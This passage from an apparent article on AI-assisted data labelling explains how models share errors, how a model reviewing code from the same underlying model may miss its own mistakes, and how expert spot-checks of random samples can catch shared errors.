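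Tseng and colleagues also had three models discuss the items they disagreed about. Discussion improved accuracy, but one of the reasoning models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, rarely changed its label even when another model had the right one. Discussion is unlikely to help when all three models start with the wrong label.

Gehrmann's results suggest that models often make the same mistakes. Two of the models he tested on article summaries, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5, agreed with each other 89% of the time. If their errors were independent, two models that each match the human labels 72% of the time would agree on only about 60% of yes-or-no questions. To agree on 89%, they must both differ from the human label on about 22.5% of questions, which means that when one differs, the other does too about 80% of the time. Some of these shared differences may be mistakes in the human labels, but a second model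 still provides much less independent evidence than a second person with different knowledge.

The problem is worse if the labelling model and the model in training have learned the same error. If both have learned that lisinopril and ibuprofen don't interact, the labelling model will choose Answer A, and training will reinforce the error in the other model. Trębacz and colleagues face this risk because the same underlying model writes OpenAI's code and reviews it. They watch for it by comparing how often programmers change code in response to the reviewer's comments. Programmers did so after 46% of comments on the model's code and 53% of comments on human-written code. The team considers the reviewer similarly effective on both. The gap could arise because the model misses its own mistakes, but it could also come from differences between the two kinds of code.

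Developers can look for shared errors by having experts check a random sample of the labels that all the models agree on. If 2% of those labels are wrong, a sample of 150 has about a 95% chance of including at least one wrong label. The experts have to check the facts without seeing the models' labels.
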